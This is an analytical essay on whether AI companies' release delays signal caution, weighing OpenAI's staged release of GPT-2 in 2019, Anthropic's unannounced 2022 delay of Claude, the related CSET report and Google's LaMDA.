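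Completing a short delay may do little to signal caution. Even a careless company can do it, and Quek's results suggest that audiences may give no credit for it. Still, it would often be unfair to treat a short delay as half-hearted. A developer may delay for ten days because its tests take ten days, whereas Country X in Quek's experiments could choose any cost on the scale. The experiments also don't show how short is too short, since a cost of 2 on Quek's scale doesn't correspond to any number of days or dollars.

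### Threats and reassurance

Quek's participants judged a threat of war, but a company that withholds a model is usually trying to reassure people. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder, partly because it is harder to tie one's hands. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but voters who distrust the other country have little reason to punish a leader who breaks a promise to cooperate with it. Experiments have found that the public punishes broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. AI companies may face a similar problem, since customers who want a model are unlikely to punish its developer for launching it early.

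According to Yoder, reassuring gestures also tend to be costly for honest senders, who are therefore reluctant to send strong signals. Weaker signals are easier for dishonest senders to copy. Delaying a release has the same drawback, because a cautious developer loses sales too.

People may also believe hostile signals more readily than friendly ones. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, *Quick on the Draw* found that people took mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. Laboratory tests of reassurance in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* were somewhat more encouraging. Signals had effects in the direction theory predicts, but participants cooperated less often than predicted, and success depended heavily on how much they trusted each other beforehand. If people respond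 to companies in the same way, Quek's ratings probably overstate how persuasive a delay would be, especially from a company its audience already distrusts.

A signal can also be persuasive without being accurate. Country X was fictional, so no rating of its threat could be right or wrong. The senders in the 2016 experiments were real people, and those who sank costs were more likely to be determined, but the receivers did not act on that information. An AI company's audience could likewise ignore an informative signal, or it could make the opposite mistake and believe a well-worded announcement that any developer could have made.

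## Publicity as a motive: GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and at its best it produced a page or more of coherent news or fiction. In its announcement of February 14, 2019, OpenAI said that getting a good sample took a few tries. Even on subjects common online, such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable.

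OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information such as passwords). It released only a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

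OpenAI claimed a modest benefit from withholding the model. It knew that some researchers could reproduce it, so the decision would only limit how many organisations had such a model at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. The company promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, but it set no date or condition for release.

### How withholding became staged release

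OpenAI added the term "staged release" to its February web page in May, when it published a second, larger version of GPT-2. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance. OpenAI's later accounts don't mention the revision. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report by OpenAI staff and outside researchers, says the company adopted staged release in February. In November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan".

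| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four sizes, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report, a better detector |

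(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Perhaps OpenAI planned from the start to publish everything in stages and didn't mention it. But readers in February saw a company withholding a model indefinitely, which makes a more dramatic story than publishing everything within nine months and requires a greater sacrifice. Journalists wrote about indefinite withholding, although OpenAI ended up making only the smaller sacrifice of a temporary delay.

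### What OpenAI did between releases

OpenAI called its approach "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. As *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains, people who find a software flaw have long told its maker first and the public later. This gives the maker time to fix it. No single company could fix the public's tendency to believe fake text, so a delay would help only if people used it to build detectors, study the danger or become more skeptical.

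OpenAI negotiated agreements with four research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, and gave them access to versions of GPT-2 it had not published.

The Cornell researchers tested whether people believed GPT-2's output. According to OpenAI's August update, 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, which made the model look better but also imitated how a real propagandist might work. In a follow-up study that used an automated process, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Solaiman and colleagues reported that readers often explained away inaccuracies because the story seemed plausible,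 which helps explain why the larger models scored only slightly higher.

OpenAI wrote that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to publish the full model. That is a reasonable consideration, but OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had published in August, which accounted for most of the increase (0.65 of 0.84 points). A developer that always compares the next version with the last one may approve a series of small steps whose total it would not have accepted at the start. In the same August post that announced the release of a larger model, OpenAI wrote that the credibility results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

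Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone was attempting it.

OpenAI's own first detector, tested on equal numbers of human and machine texts, was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the full one, where guessing would score 50%. By November the company had a detector that was right about 95% of the time. It still thought this too low for a detector working alone, and had earlier suggested that a usable system might need 99.9% or more. For example, if one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time for both kinds, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written posts in a set of 10,000, but also 495 of the 9,900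 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

The evidence on actual misuse came mostly from monitoring online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit public plans, but no direct misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

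Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that public forums are a poor place to look for skilled attackers. A criminal group or an intelligence service is unlikely to announce its plans there. The monitoring also took place mostly when only the smaller versions were public, so it could not show that the full model was harmless.

They attributed the talk of misuse to the media attention that followed the February announcement. If they were right, some of the people OpenAI was worried about got the idea of misusing GPT-2 from the company's own publicity. A laboratory that cared only about preventing misuse might have kept quiet, although it could not then have started a debate about how researchers should publish.

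### The case that OpenAI wanted the attention

Among the researchers who suspected a bid for media attention, *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) cites Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way of creating hype. Spelled out, the accusation has four steps:

1. OpenAI sought out journalists.
2. Talk of danger made their stories bigger.
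3. The attention was valuable to OpenAI.
4. A laboratory with no concern about misuse would therefore have withheld the model too.

There is good evidence that OpenAI sought out journalists. It emailed selected reporters in advance, under embargo, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. Companies with news ordinarily do this, but it was less usual to let reporters use a model that other researchers could not. VentureBeat mentioned its access in a headline, *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model*. The language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model and no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

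Talk of danger shaped the coverage. The Guardian's headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators", while The Verge's was milder, *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019). The Next Web thought that few outlets had covered the research straightforwardly, and blamed OpenAI for discussing a particular model and the general ethics of releasing models in the same email. OpenAI answered that it had never meant to call GPT-2 dangerous. It said it was not certain that the model was safe, and was more concerned about text generators in general.

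Only the extra attention from withholding GPT-2 can support the accusation of publicity-seeking, because the model would have made news anyway. Every layperson Howard spoke to about it reacted with "stunned amazement", and he thought the academics who saw nothing new in it had missed why other people cared.

The attention plausibly benefited OpenAI, though the benefit is hard to measure. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, set out the publicity theory more fairly than most of its supporters. Lowe observed that news coverage would increase public recognition of the laboratory and the perceived value of its safety work. Since OpenAI was a non-profit, coverage probably also brought in donations. By August, MIT Technology Review was calling OpenAI a for-profit. If it was one, the attention might have attracted investors instead.

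The accusation depends on its last step, the claim that any laboratory would have done what OpenAI did, but critics spent the least time on it. If withholding a model was an easy way to get attention, other laboratories should have tried it. Lowe mentions a researcher who pointed out that DeepMind could have done the same with WaveNet, its generator of realistic speech, and who praised DeepMind for not doing so. Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, wrote that no AI laboratory had ever before refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. Other laboratories may not have thought of withholding a model, or may have cared more about their standing with researchers, but their behavior is some evidence against the claim.

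### How defenders answered

Lowe said that outsiders could not know whether OpenAI was mainly after influence and money. He believed the company because he knew many of the people there. That may have been a good reason for him, but it doesn't help readers who don't know them.

Outsiders can judge OpenAI's motives by what it did before it had a model to promote. In its charter, published almost a year before it announced GPT-2, the company predicted that safety concerns would reduce how much it published. Howard pointed out that the lead author of a long report on malicious uses of AI now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision to withhold the model. The worry about misuse therefore predated the launch. A laboratory known for warning about AI does have more to gain than others from a frightening product, but OpenAI's history of such warnings makes the decision look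 more like part of a settled outlook than a stunt.

The work between releases is also hard to explain as publicity alone, because negotiating legal agreements and training detectors is slow and attracts little press. But the staged releases produced new headlines, including one in MIT Technology Review in August about a "fake-news-spewing AI", so they also suited a company that wanted attention. OpenAI gave away the full model in November, which is better evidence against a different suspicion, that the company was keeping a valuable asset to itself.

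Some of OpenAI's defenders argued that it could be right to withhold GPT-2 even if the model was not very dangerous. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (Zelikman, 2019), published in The Gradient, argued that researchers should practise on lower-stakes cases to develop expectations and guidelines for harder ones. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and would have to create them where none existed. OpenAI's decision to complete the staged release in November fits this account. Other developers had by then released larger models, which left little safety reason to continue with the stages, and OpenAI said it had completed them to give the community a full test case.

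Rehearsal explains why a sincere laboratory might withhold a model it was unsure about. But it also weakens the warning, because if a developer sometimes withholds models for practice, outsiders can't infer that a withheld model is dangerous. Many readers made that inference in February. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the attempt to design a gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

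The staged release of GPT-2 had some success as a rehearsal for later releases. Etzioni's institute and the University of Washington released their text generator, Grover, in stages. The company AI21 Labs published only a version of its model that matched the size of the GPT-2 and Grover models already available. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought staging had achieved little for GPT-2 because the model was easy to copy, but that later projects would now consider staged release.

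### What withholding cost OpenAI

OpenAI had no product to sell and would otherwise have given GPT-2 away, so withholding it meant forgoing almost no revenue. The cost of training the model does not count as a cost of withholding it, because OpenAI had already spent that money. Staff time spent on partnerships, monitoring and detection was an expense, but its size is unknown, and some of that work would have been useful research anyway.

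The main drawback for OpenAI was the loss of researchers' goodwill. Shevlane, whose Oxford dissertation includes a case study of GPT-2, describes open sharing as "routine and expected" among AI researchers, and OpenAI had put openness in its name. The AI researcher Yann LeCun joked that since every new human could spread fake news, perhaps people should stop making babies. Lowe saw "a particular kind of hatred" on social media. Clark (2024) recalled in *Import AI 375* that the release was "extremely unpopular" and that people had taken it for odd marketing, an offence against academic norms, or the work of naive young people making claims about a world they didn't understand.

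Zhang made a more substantial criticism. He argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's code, and that if an influential laboratory stopped sharing, others might follow. He also worried that, although people would trust OpenAI's results because of its earlier open work, a dishonest laboratory could use the same excuse to keep anyone from checking its results.

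The damage was probably smaller than the loudest reactions suggest. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that they generally preferred encouraging colleagues to share their work to requiring it, with no significant difference between academic and industry researchers. Other audiences approved of the decision. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later led its policy research, has said that many security experts thanked the company for its caution.

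It is also unclear how much of this hostility OpenAI expected, and the hostility is evidence of its motives only if OpenAI expected it. By May, OpenAI knew what researchers thought and could have ended the argument by publishing everything, but it waited another six months. That wait is better evidence of sincerity than the announcement, although the hostility had eased by then because OpenAI had compromised with its critics. Zhang had suggested in February that if OpenAI really thought the model was dangerous, it should commit to publishing it by a specific date in the near future. OpenAI ended up doing something similar, but without committing to a date.

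Withholding the full model had drawbacks for people outside OpenAI too. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes a doctor from Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts in only 24 hours, and could have done so much earlier if OpenAI had released the full model at once. The staged release also made it harder for independent researchers to evaluate the model. These harms matter in deciding whether OpenAI was right, but they are weak evidence of its motives, since a careless company would have been just as willing to impose them on others.

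GPT-2 comes close to the case in which cautious and incautious developers would both withhold a model, because there was almost no revenue at stake and a good deal of publicity on offer. Withholding it is still some evidence of caution because it lost OpenAI goodwill. Suppose an observer guessed that an incautious laboratory was two-thirds as likely as a cautious one to do what OpenAI did. If they began with a 0.4 chance that OpenAI was cautious, they should then have raised it to 0.5.

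### The copy from Brown University

In February, Howard guessed that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, and Zelikman expected a copy to be online within a few months. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, but that nobody had yet published a full-size copy. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published theirs, partly to prove that it could be done and that withholding the model was therefore futile.

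Critics had a strong argument that withholding GPT-2 brought little benefit. OpenAI's decision gave about six months' protection against anyone with the skill and money to train such a model, and after August, withholding the full version protected very little. Howard had estimated that a copy would cost around $100,000, which the foreign governments he feared most could easily pay. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that staging would mainly affect less capable attackers, but their monitoring had found that the less capable people who talked about misusing GPT-2 showed no sign of being able to do it.

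Still, six months was roughly what OpenAI had asked for. It had said from the start that others could reproduce the model, so the Brown copy did not refute its stated reason for withholding GPT-2. Copying was also harder than the Brown release suggested. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with as many parameters as GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after discussions with other researchers. In *Addendum*, he wrote that his version matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

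Leahy's change of mind shows that the delay depended partly on other people's cooperation, which OpenAI's approach both encouraged and discouraged. Clark suspects that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published GPT-2 from the start, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong.

Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed defences more than it slowed copying, since large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. The detection research only partly supports this. Solaiman and colleagues detected GPT-2's output better with a model not built to generate text than with a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training that detector required samples of the full model's writing, but OpenAI had published a large set of them in May. Outsiders could therefore build detectors without the full model, though they could not test what an attacker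 might do by altering it.

The copy also suggests that OpenAI gave up less by withholding GPT-2 than it might seem. A model that two graduates can reproduce within six months is not much of a commercial secret, and by August Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Because GPT-2 was easy to reproduce, withholding it was less useful but also less of a sacrifice, which makes the decision weaker evidence of caution.

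### Whether later harmlessness proves the caution false

People cite GPT-2 as a false alarm because it did not flood the internet with propaganda and was a weak model by later standards. OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2025, when its *How we think about safety and alignment* gave GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. The company explained that it had expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap, so that practising on weaker systems was the only way to prepare. An earlier, harsher wording, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the level of caution "disproportionate".

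Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected publicly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his view that no part of the GPT-2 decision was based on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, just as the company now recommended. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to justify a delay. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* describes how he distinguished the way the risk looked beforehand from the way it looked afterwards.

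Brundage's distinction is correct. Suppose that in February 2019 there was a 1 in 20 chance that publishing GPT-2 immediately would do 100 units of harm, and that a delay would prevent this but do 1 unit of harm itself. The expected harm from publishing is 5 units, so the delay is clearly worthwhile, even though 19 times out of 20 nothing would have happened without it. Sensible precautions against unlikely harms usually turn out not to have been needed. The quiet outcome is also only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, because someone who put the risk at 5% and someone who put it at zero would both have expected nothing to happen.

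OpenAI was also right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about the timing. Clark wrote in 2024 that everything on the company's list had happened, though mostly much later and with far better systems, and that the effects had so far been less significant than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models, mass-producing low-grade text to make money, was not on the list. Clark also thought that the company had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, whereas misuse spread only once the tools became very easy to use.

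Within weeks of the decision, Zhang made a fairer criticism that relied only on what people could have known in February 2019. He examined OpenAI's showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns, and noted that the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He argued that none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. He also thought the best protection against fake text was for everyone to know about it, just as people had learned to allow for Photoshop.

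Clark has conceded part of this, writing that OpenAI did not do enough experiments to justify each misuse on its list and did none to support its warning about impersonation. Most of the evidence came from the partner studies, after the headlines. This suggests that OpenAI announced its fears too confidently, but hardly that it should have released the model before testing it, since a developer can't recall a model's weights once they are public.

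The caution may have been sincere even if it was excessive, since people who give something up to avoid a danger they overestimate are still being cautious. A false alarm is only slightly more likely to come from a publicity-seeker. Suppose that a cautious laboratory's warnings prove right one time in five and a publicity-seeker's one time in 20. The model then turns out harmless 80% of the time for the cautious laboratory and 95% for the publicity-seeker, so an observer who was evenly divided about the laboratory's motives should lower the chance of sincerity only from 0.5 to about 0.46. Ten independent false alarms would lower it to about 0.15. One false alarm is therefore weak evidence against a laboratory's sincerity, but repeated ones would be stronger, and two of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Clark and Dario Amodei, went on to help found Anthropic and to issue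 more warnings of this kind.

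## A delay no outsider could see: Claude in 2022

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, trained its first chatbot, an early version of Claude, in 2022 and held it back without telling the public it existed. OpenAI, by contrast, had announced GPT-2 and the decision to withhold it on the same day. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March.

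Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude made no headlines in 2022, so it is hard to argue that the company did it for publicity. This makes the delay appealing as evidence of caution, but the public learned of it only as it was ending, and nearly everything outsiders know about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic.

### What people outside Anthropic can confirm

There is good evidence that the early Claude existed. In April 2022 Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, a paper about chatbots it had trained with human feedback, so specialists knew then that the company could build one. OpenAI, its main rival, heard about a chatbot at Anthropic in mid-November, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). These people were describing events inside OpenAI and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

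Anthropic had a chatbot months before it launched one, but its reason for waiting is much harder to check. The known public accounts come from the company and its founders, or from writers repeating them. The earliest dates from March 2023, when ChatGPT had already made the demand for chatbots clear.

### How the explanation changed

The earliest account of the delay is two sentences in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay dated March 8. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The sentences come from a passage about research that makes models more capable, most of which Anthropic said it kept to itself to avoid speeding up progress.

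Anthropic launched Claude commercially six days later, so it had a product to promote when it first told the story. But it gave the story very little emphasis, and the passage doesn't mention lost revenue, which a company trying to advertise a sacrifice would probably have included.

Time magazine's 2024 profile of Anthropic says training ended in summer rather than spring. The two dates could both be right if the company trained a first version in spring and kept working on it. The reported reasons for the delay also differ slightly. Cliffipedia, an online encyclopedia, gives the summer date and says Anthropic cited a need for more internal safety testing and a wish not to start a hazardous race. Needing more safety testing means the company isn't sure the product is ready, which is different from having another use for the model in safety research.

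Tom Brown, a co-founder, seems to have added a practical reason for the delay in an August 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a machine-written summary, says that Anthropic built a version of Claude for the workplace chat program Slack in mid-2022, but held back a public launch because it was uncertain about the effect on society and its systems for serving users were underdeveloped. A second automatic summary, InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, says the company hesitated to launch products until ChatGPT's success showed their potential. Automatic summaries can distort what a speaker meant, but if these are roughly right, Brown's account deserves extra weight because a founder gains nothing by admitting that the company wasn't ready.

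Amodei gave the most dramatic account of the delay in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath that Tech Newsday covered in *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (February 25, 2026). He said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. Once another company had launched, the race had begun and Anthropic felt free to follow. NDTV quoted him calling the decision "very commercially expensive" and saying Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that."

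Amodei also said that the decision was well documented. The documents do show that Anthropic held Claude back. The 2023 essay, published about three years before the podcast, also gives something close to the arms-race motive. It warns about competitive races and attributes the launch to the narrowing gap with public models. It does not include the claim that the delay was very expensive. Amodei made that claim about three months before Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, when it was already widely known how much money ChatGPT had made.

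### The Georgetown case study

The delay owes much of its reputation as a costly signal to *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. Most of the report is about governments, but one of its three case studies compares Anthropic's delay of Claude with the system card on GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published when it launched the model in March 2023.

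The report found that researchers had welcomed the system card, but that it had done less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. It concluded that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card's intended signal, although nobody had designed the launch as a signal. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous "research preview" and built it from a model that customers were already using widely, which is presumably why it published no comparable safety testing. But ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

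The report judged Anthropic favorably in the comparison. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause. Anthropic had given up possible future revenue, which the report called an installment cost. It said the company did this to promote industry norms and shared expectations about responsible development, and did not intend to recover the money through a larger market share.

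That account of the aim is hard to accept. In 2022, the delay couldn't promote a norm among companies that didn't know about it. Anthropic could have promoted one by revealing the delay afterwards, but its two sentences in March 2023 don't mention norms or call on anyone to follow its example. The delay looks more like the report's own description of ChatGPT, as something the company did for other purposes and observers later interpreted as a signal.

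### Whether the lost revenue was an installment cost

The report defines installment costs in two ways. Its summary describes them as commitments for which the sender will pay "in the future instead of the present". The case study describes them as fixed costs that the sender cannot offset over time, a definition that would fit sunk costs almost as well.

The Claude delay fits the first definition in one respect. Anthropic would have lost the revenue gradually, after deciding to wait. But it had made no commitment. It could have launched Claude on any day in 2022 without breaking its word, because it hadn't given its word to the public. (Whether it privately promised some people that it would not lead the field in capability is a separate dispute.)

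Quek's definition, which the report draws on, also requires the sender to bear the loss regardless of what others do. Anthropic's delay, as Amodei describes it, does not meet this condition. He says that the company waited only until someone else launched, so the size of its loss depended on its competitors. If OpenAI had released a chatbot in August, the delay would have been short and Anthropic would have lost little. If nobody had released one, the delay might have lasted for years.

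By the time outsiders could evaluate the delay, it was over and Anthropic had already forgone the revenue, so for them it was a sunk cost that did not commit Anthropic to anything in the future. Even a true installment cost might not have been much more persuasive, since installment costs had little effect on Quek's participants.

### Altman's quarrel with Toner

Toner was a director of OpenAI when CSET published the report. According to The New York Times, Altman, the company's chief executive, complained in an email to colleagues that the case study seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts and praise Anthropic's approach. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the report was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight,"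 he added. Toner defended the report as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand what AI developers intend.

Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board, as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* also reported. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a source's allegation, first published in The New Yorker, that he falsely portrayed some directors as supporting her removal. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors, and OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about this. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired Altman. He returned within five days, and she lost her seat.

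The pseudonymous writer Gwern suspected the report was only a pretext. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), Gwern argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and make the majority permanent. If so, Altman's anger is very weak evidence about the Claude passage.

If Altman was sincere, he thought that praise for a competitor's caution could do his company real damage. That supports one assumption of the worked example about costly signals, that a reputation for caution is valuable. In the extracts from his email, he writes about the harm done by saying that Anthropic had delayed Claude, but doesn't dispute that it had. Toner's position couldn't settle why Anthropic had waited, because a seat on OpenAI's board gave her no access to Anthropic's discussions in 2022, even if it made her praise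 for a rival look impartial.

CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios that some of the companies' signals had gone well and that the centre was unsure about others. He said "the jury is still out" on how well such signalling works.

### What a secret delay can prove

In 2022, the only people who could have known about Anthropic's decision to delay Claude were its staff, perhaps some investors and, by November, some people at OpenAI who had heard a rumor. The delay therefore could not have influenced governments or the public as a signal of caution until March 2023 at the earliest.

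Yet secrecy can make an act better evidence once people find out about it. In the worked example, an incautious developer might delay a model for publicity or a good reputation, but a secret delay brings neither. If the delay would be secret, an incautious developer gets −*L* by waiting, where *L* is the revenue it expects to lose, and 0 by launching, so it launches whenever *L* is above 0. A cautious developer gets 60 − *L* by waiting, because it values the avoided harm at 60, so it waits if *L* is below 60. When *L* was 30, incautious developers copied the delay four times in nine if observers were watching, but none would copy it in secret.

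Anthropic may have expected to tell the story eventually. An incautious developer with what it thought was an even chance of convincing everyone later would expect a reputational gain of 25, half of the full 50. That is still less than the 30 it would lose by waiting, so it would launch.

The same reasoning limits how much the company can have expected to lose. At a loss of 80, even the cautious developer in the example would launch if it expected no credit for waiting. A company that really waited in secret either cared a great deal about the harm or did not expect the delay to be very expensive. Amodei's description of the cost fits a company that cared a great deal, but it also fits one that learned only later how much it had lost.

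Another advantage of revealing a delay afterwards is that the developer can no longer cut it short. A developer that announces a delay in advance can get credit for it and then launch early, but Anthropic had already completed its delay when it told the public.

The drawback is that a company chooses which delays to reveal and how to describe them. Every large developer has had models that came out late or never came out. A developer whose model was late because of bugs can say years later that it was being careful, and no outsider was watching closely enough to contradict it. It can also keep quiet about the launches it rushed.

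A developer could reduce this problem without giving up secrecy by writing down its reasons when it makes the decision and depositing the dated document with an outside auditor, to be opened later. The document would show only what the company wrote at the time, but it would rule out a motive thought of later. A memo from 2022 would therefore be far better evidence of why Claude was delayed than anything said on a podcast in 2026.

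### Whether a careless company would have launched

A secret delay is strong evidence only if the company could have launched and expected to profit by it. Critics can question both.

Anthropic had roughly fifty people, and Summify's account of Brown's interview suggests that it wasn't ready to serve the public. Cliffipedia records that by April 2022 the company had announced $580 million in funding, $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But it still needed time to hire the engineers and build the software to answer millions of users.

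OpenAI wasn't ready for millions of users either, and launched anyway. Staff remember that the screens monitoring ChatGPT were "always red" after the launch (TechYes, 2024), and users often saw an error page saying the service was at capacity. Anthropic could also have started smaller, with a waiting list or a high price. OpenAI was already selling programmers access to its language models, a business that doesn't need a mass audience. A shortage of servers is therefore a good explanation for why Anthropic didn't offer everyone a free chatbot in mid-2022, but it doesn't explain well why the company sold nothing at all.

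The other doubt is whether Anthropic knew how much business it might lose by waiting. According to TechYes, ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by the end of 2024 and was bringing in $4 billion. Nobody had forecast this two years earlier. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, recalled a launch meeting in a small room and a feeling of "I guess it's out there now." He and his colleagues only realised it was big the next day. If they didn't expect ChatGPT to become a huge business, Anthropic probably didn't expect to lose one by waiting.

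Hindsight is therefore a poor guide to how much Anthropic thought it was giving up by waiting. It also isn't clear that an early launch would have won the consumer market. Claude might have had ChatGPT's success, or OpenAI might have responded within weeks and overtaken Anthropic, which was much smaller.

Defenders reasonably answer that if Anthropic feared an arms race, it must have expected Claude to attract attention, because rivals race only when they see something worth racing for. A company that foresaw that reaction probably also foresaw substantial revenue, or at least a lot of interest from investors. But this argument assumes that Anthropic's stated fear of a race was real, so anyone who doubts that has no reason to accept the conclusion about revenue. And InfoCaptor's version of the Brown interview suggests that Anthropic discovered the market only when everyone else did.

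Of the things Anthropic lost by delaying Claude, investor interest is perhaps the easiest to argue for. In 2022 an impressive public demonstration would have helped almost any AI start-up raise money, even if few people went on to use the product. A careless Anthropic would therefore have had a reason to show off Claude even with no plan to sell it.

### Whether word of Claude hastened ChatGPT

In 2023 some writers on internet forums suspected that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone there had heard about Claude or seen a demonstration, though one of them was only about 30% confident. Reporting has since made part of this more plausible. Daily Sabah's sources said that OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. When rumors of Anthropic's project arrived in mid-November 2022, Altman told employees to get a chatbot ready as quickly as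 possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

The sources are anonymous. OpenAI had also already done much of the work. Some employees were developing a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was reportedly building a separate chat interface. The rumor may have affected the launch date much more than the decision to launch.

If the account is right, and launching Claude in July 2022 would have started the race, Anthropic postponed the start by about four months by holding it back. This agrees with Amodei's estimate that the world "gained a few months". But without the rumor, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, so the race may have begun about four months earlier than it would have if Anthropic had never built Claude or had kept it completely secret.

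This matters more for how much good the delay did than for what the delay reveals about Anthropic's motives. A company can sincerely try to avoid a race and fail because rumors spread. Still, a developer mainly concerned about a race has to worry about rumors as well as launches, since a competitor may react to a product that doesn't exist yet.

### Google's LaMDA

Google had a chatbot before OpenAI or Anthropic launched one. It demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 but did not release it as a public product. In August 2022 it began letting some people try a limited version. Google launched Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, only after ChatGPT came out, and opened it to the public on March 21, 2023, one week after Claude launched.

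From outside, the two companies behaved in much the same way. Each had a working chatbot, kept it from the general public, and launched soon after OpenAI did. Google also gave safety as a reason. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly turned down researchers who wanted to release an earlier chatbot, at least once because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards.

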